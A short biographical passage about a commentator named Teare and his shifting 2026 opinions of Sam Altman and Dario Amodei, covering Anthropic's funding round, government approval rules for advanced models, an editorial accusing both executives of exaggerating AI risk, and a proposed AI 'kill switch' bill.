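Teare's opinion of Altman has changed, though mostly on business and politics. In 2024 he admired what OpenAI was building and expected it to dominate. In late May 2026, after Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $900 billion valuation and overtook OpenAI, he told Keen he had been wrong about OpenAI's dominance. He still doubted Anthropic's revenue figures, and he had long been harder on its chief executive, Dario Amodei, than on Altman, calling Amodei "slightly juvenile."

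He was kinder to Altman in that conversation. Altman had stopped presenting a universal basic income as the answer to mass unemployment and now said that people should own stakes in AI platforms. Teare found this more interesting than Amodei's warnings about the damage AI could do. The idea is also close to Teare's own wealth fund.

By late June Teare was criticizing both Altman and Amodei. The US Commerce Department had told OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed government approval of the customers for their most advanced models, and Teare thought they had brought this on themselves. According to Keen in *Payback’s a Bitch, Baby!*, Teare's editorial accused Altman and Amodei of "crying wolf" about their own technology for over a year in the hope that regulation would keep out competitors. In July, according to Keen's notes, Teare made a similar complaint about the two companies' support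 for a bill in Congress requiring a "kill switch" for AI.

Teare has no known response to the New Yorker investigation in which Farrow and Marantz questioned Altman's trustworthiness. Teare's June editorial raised a related doubt. If Altman exaggerated the dangers of AI to gain an advantage over competitors, he misled the public and the government about the subject on which the old board had most needed him to be truthful.
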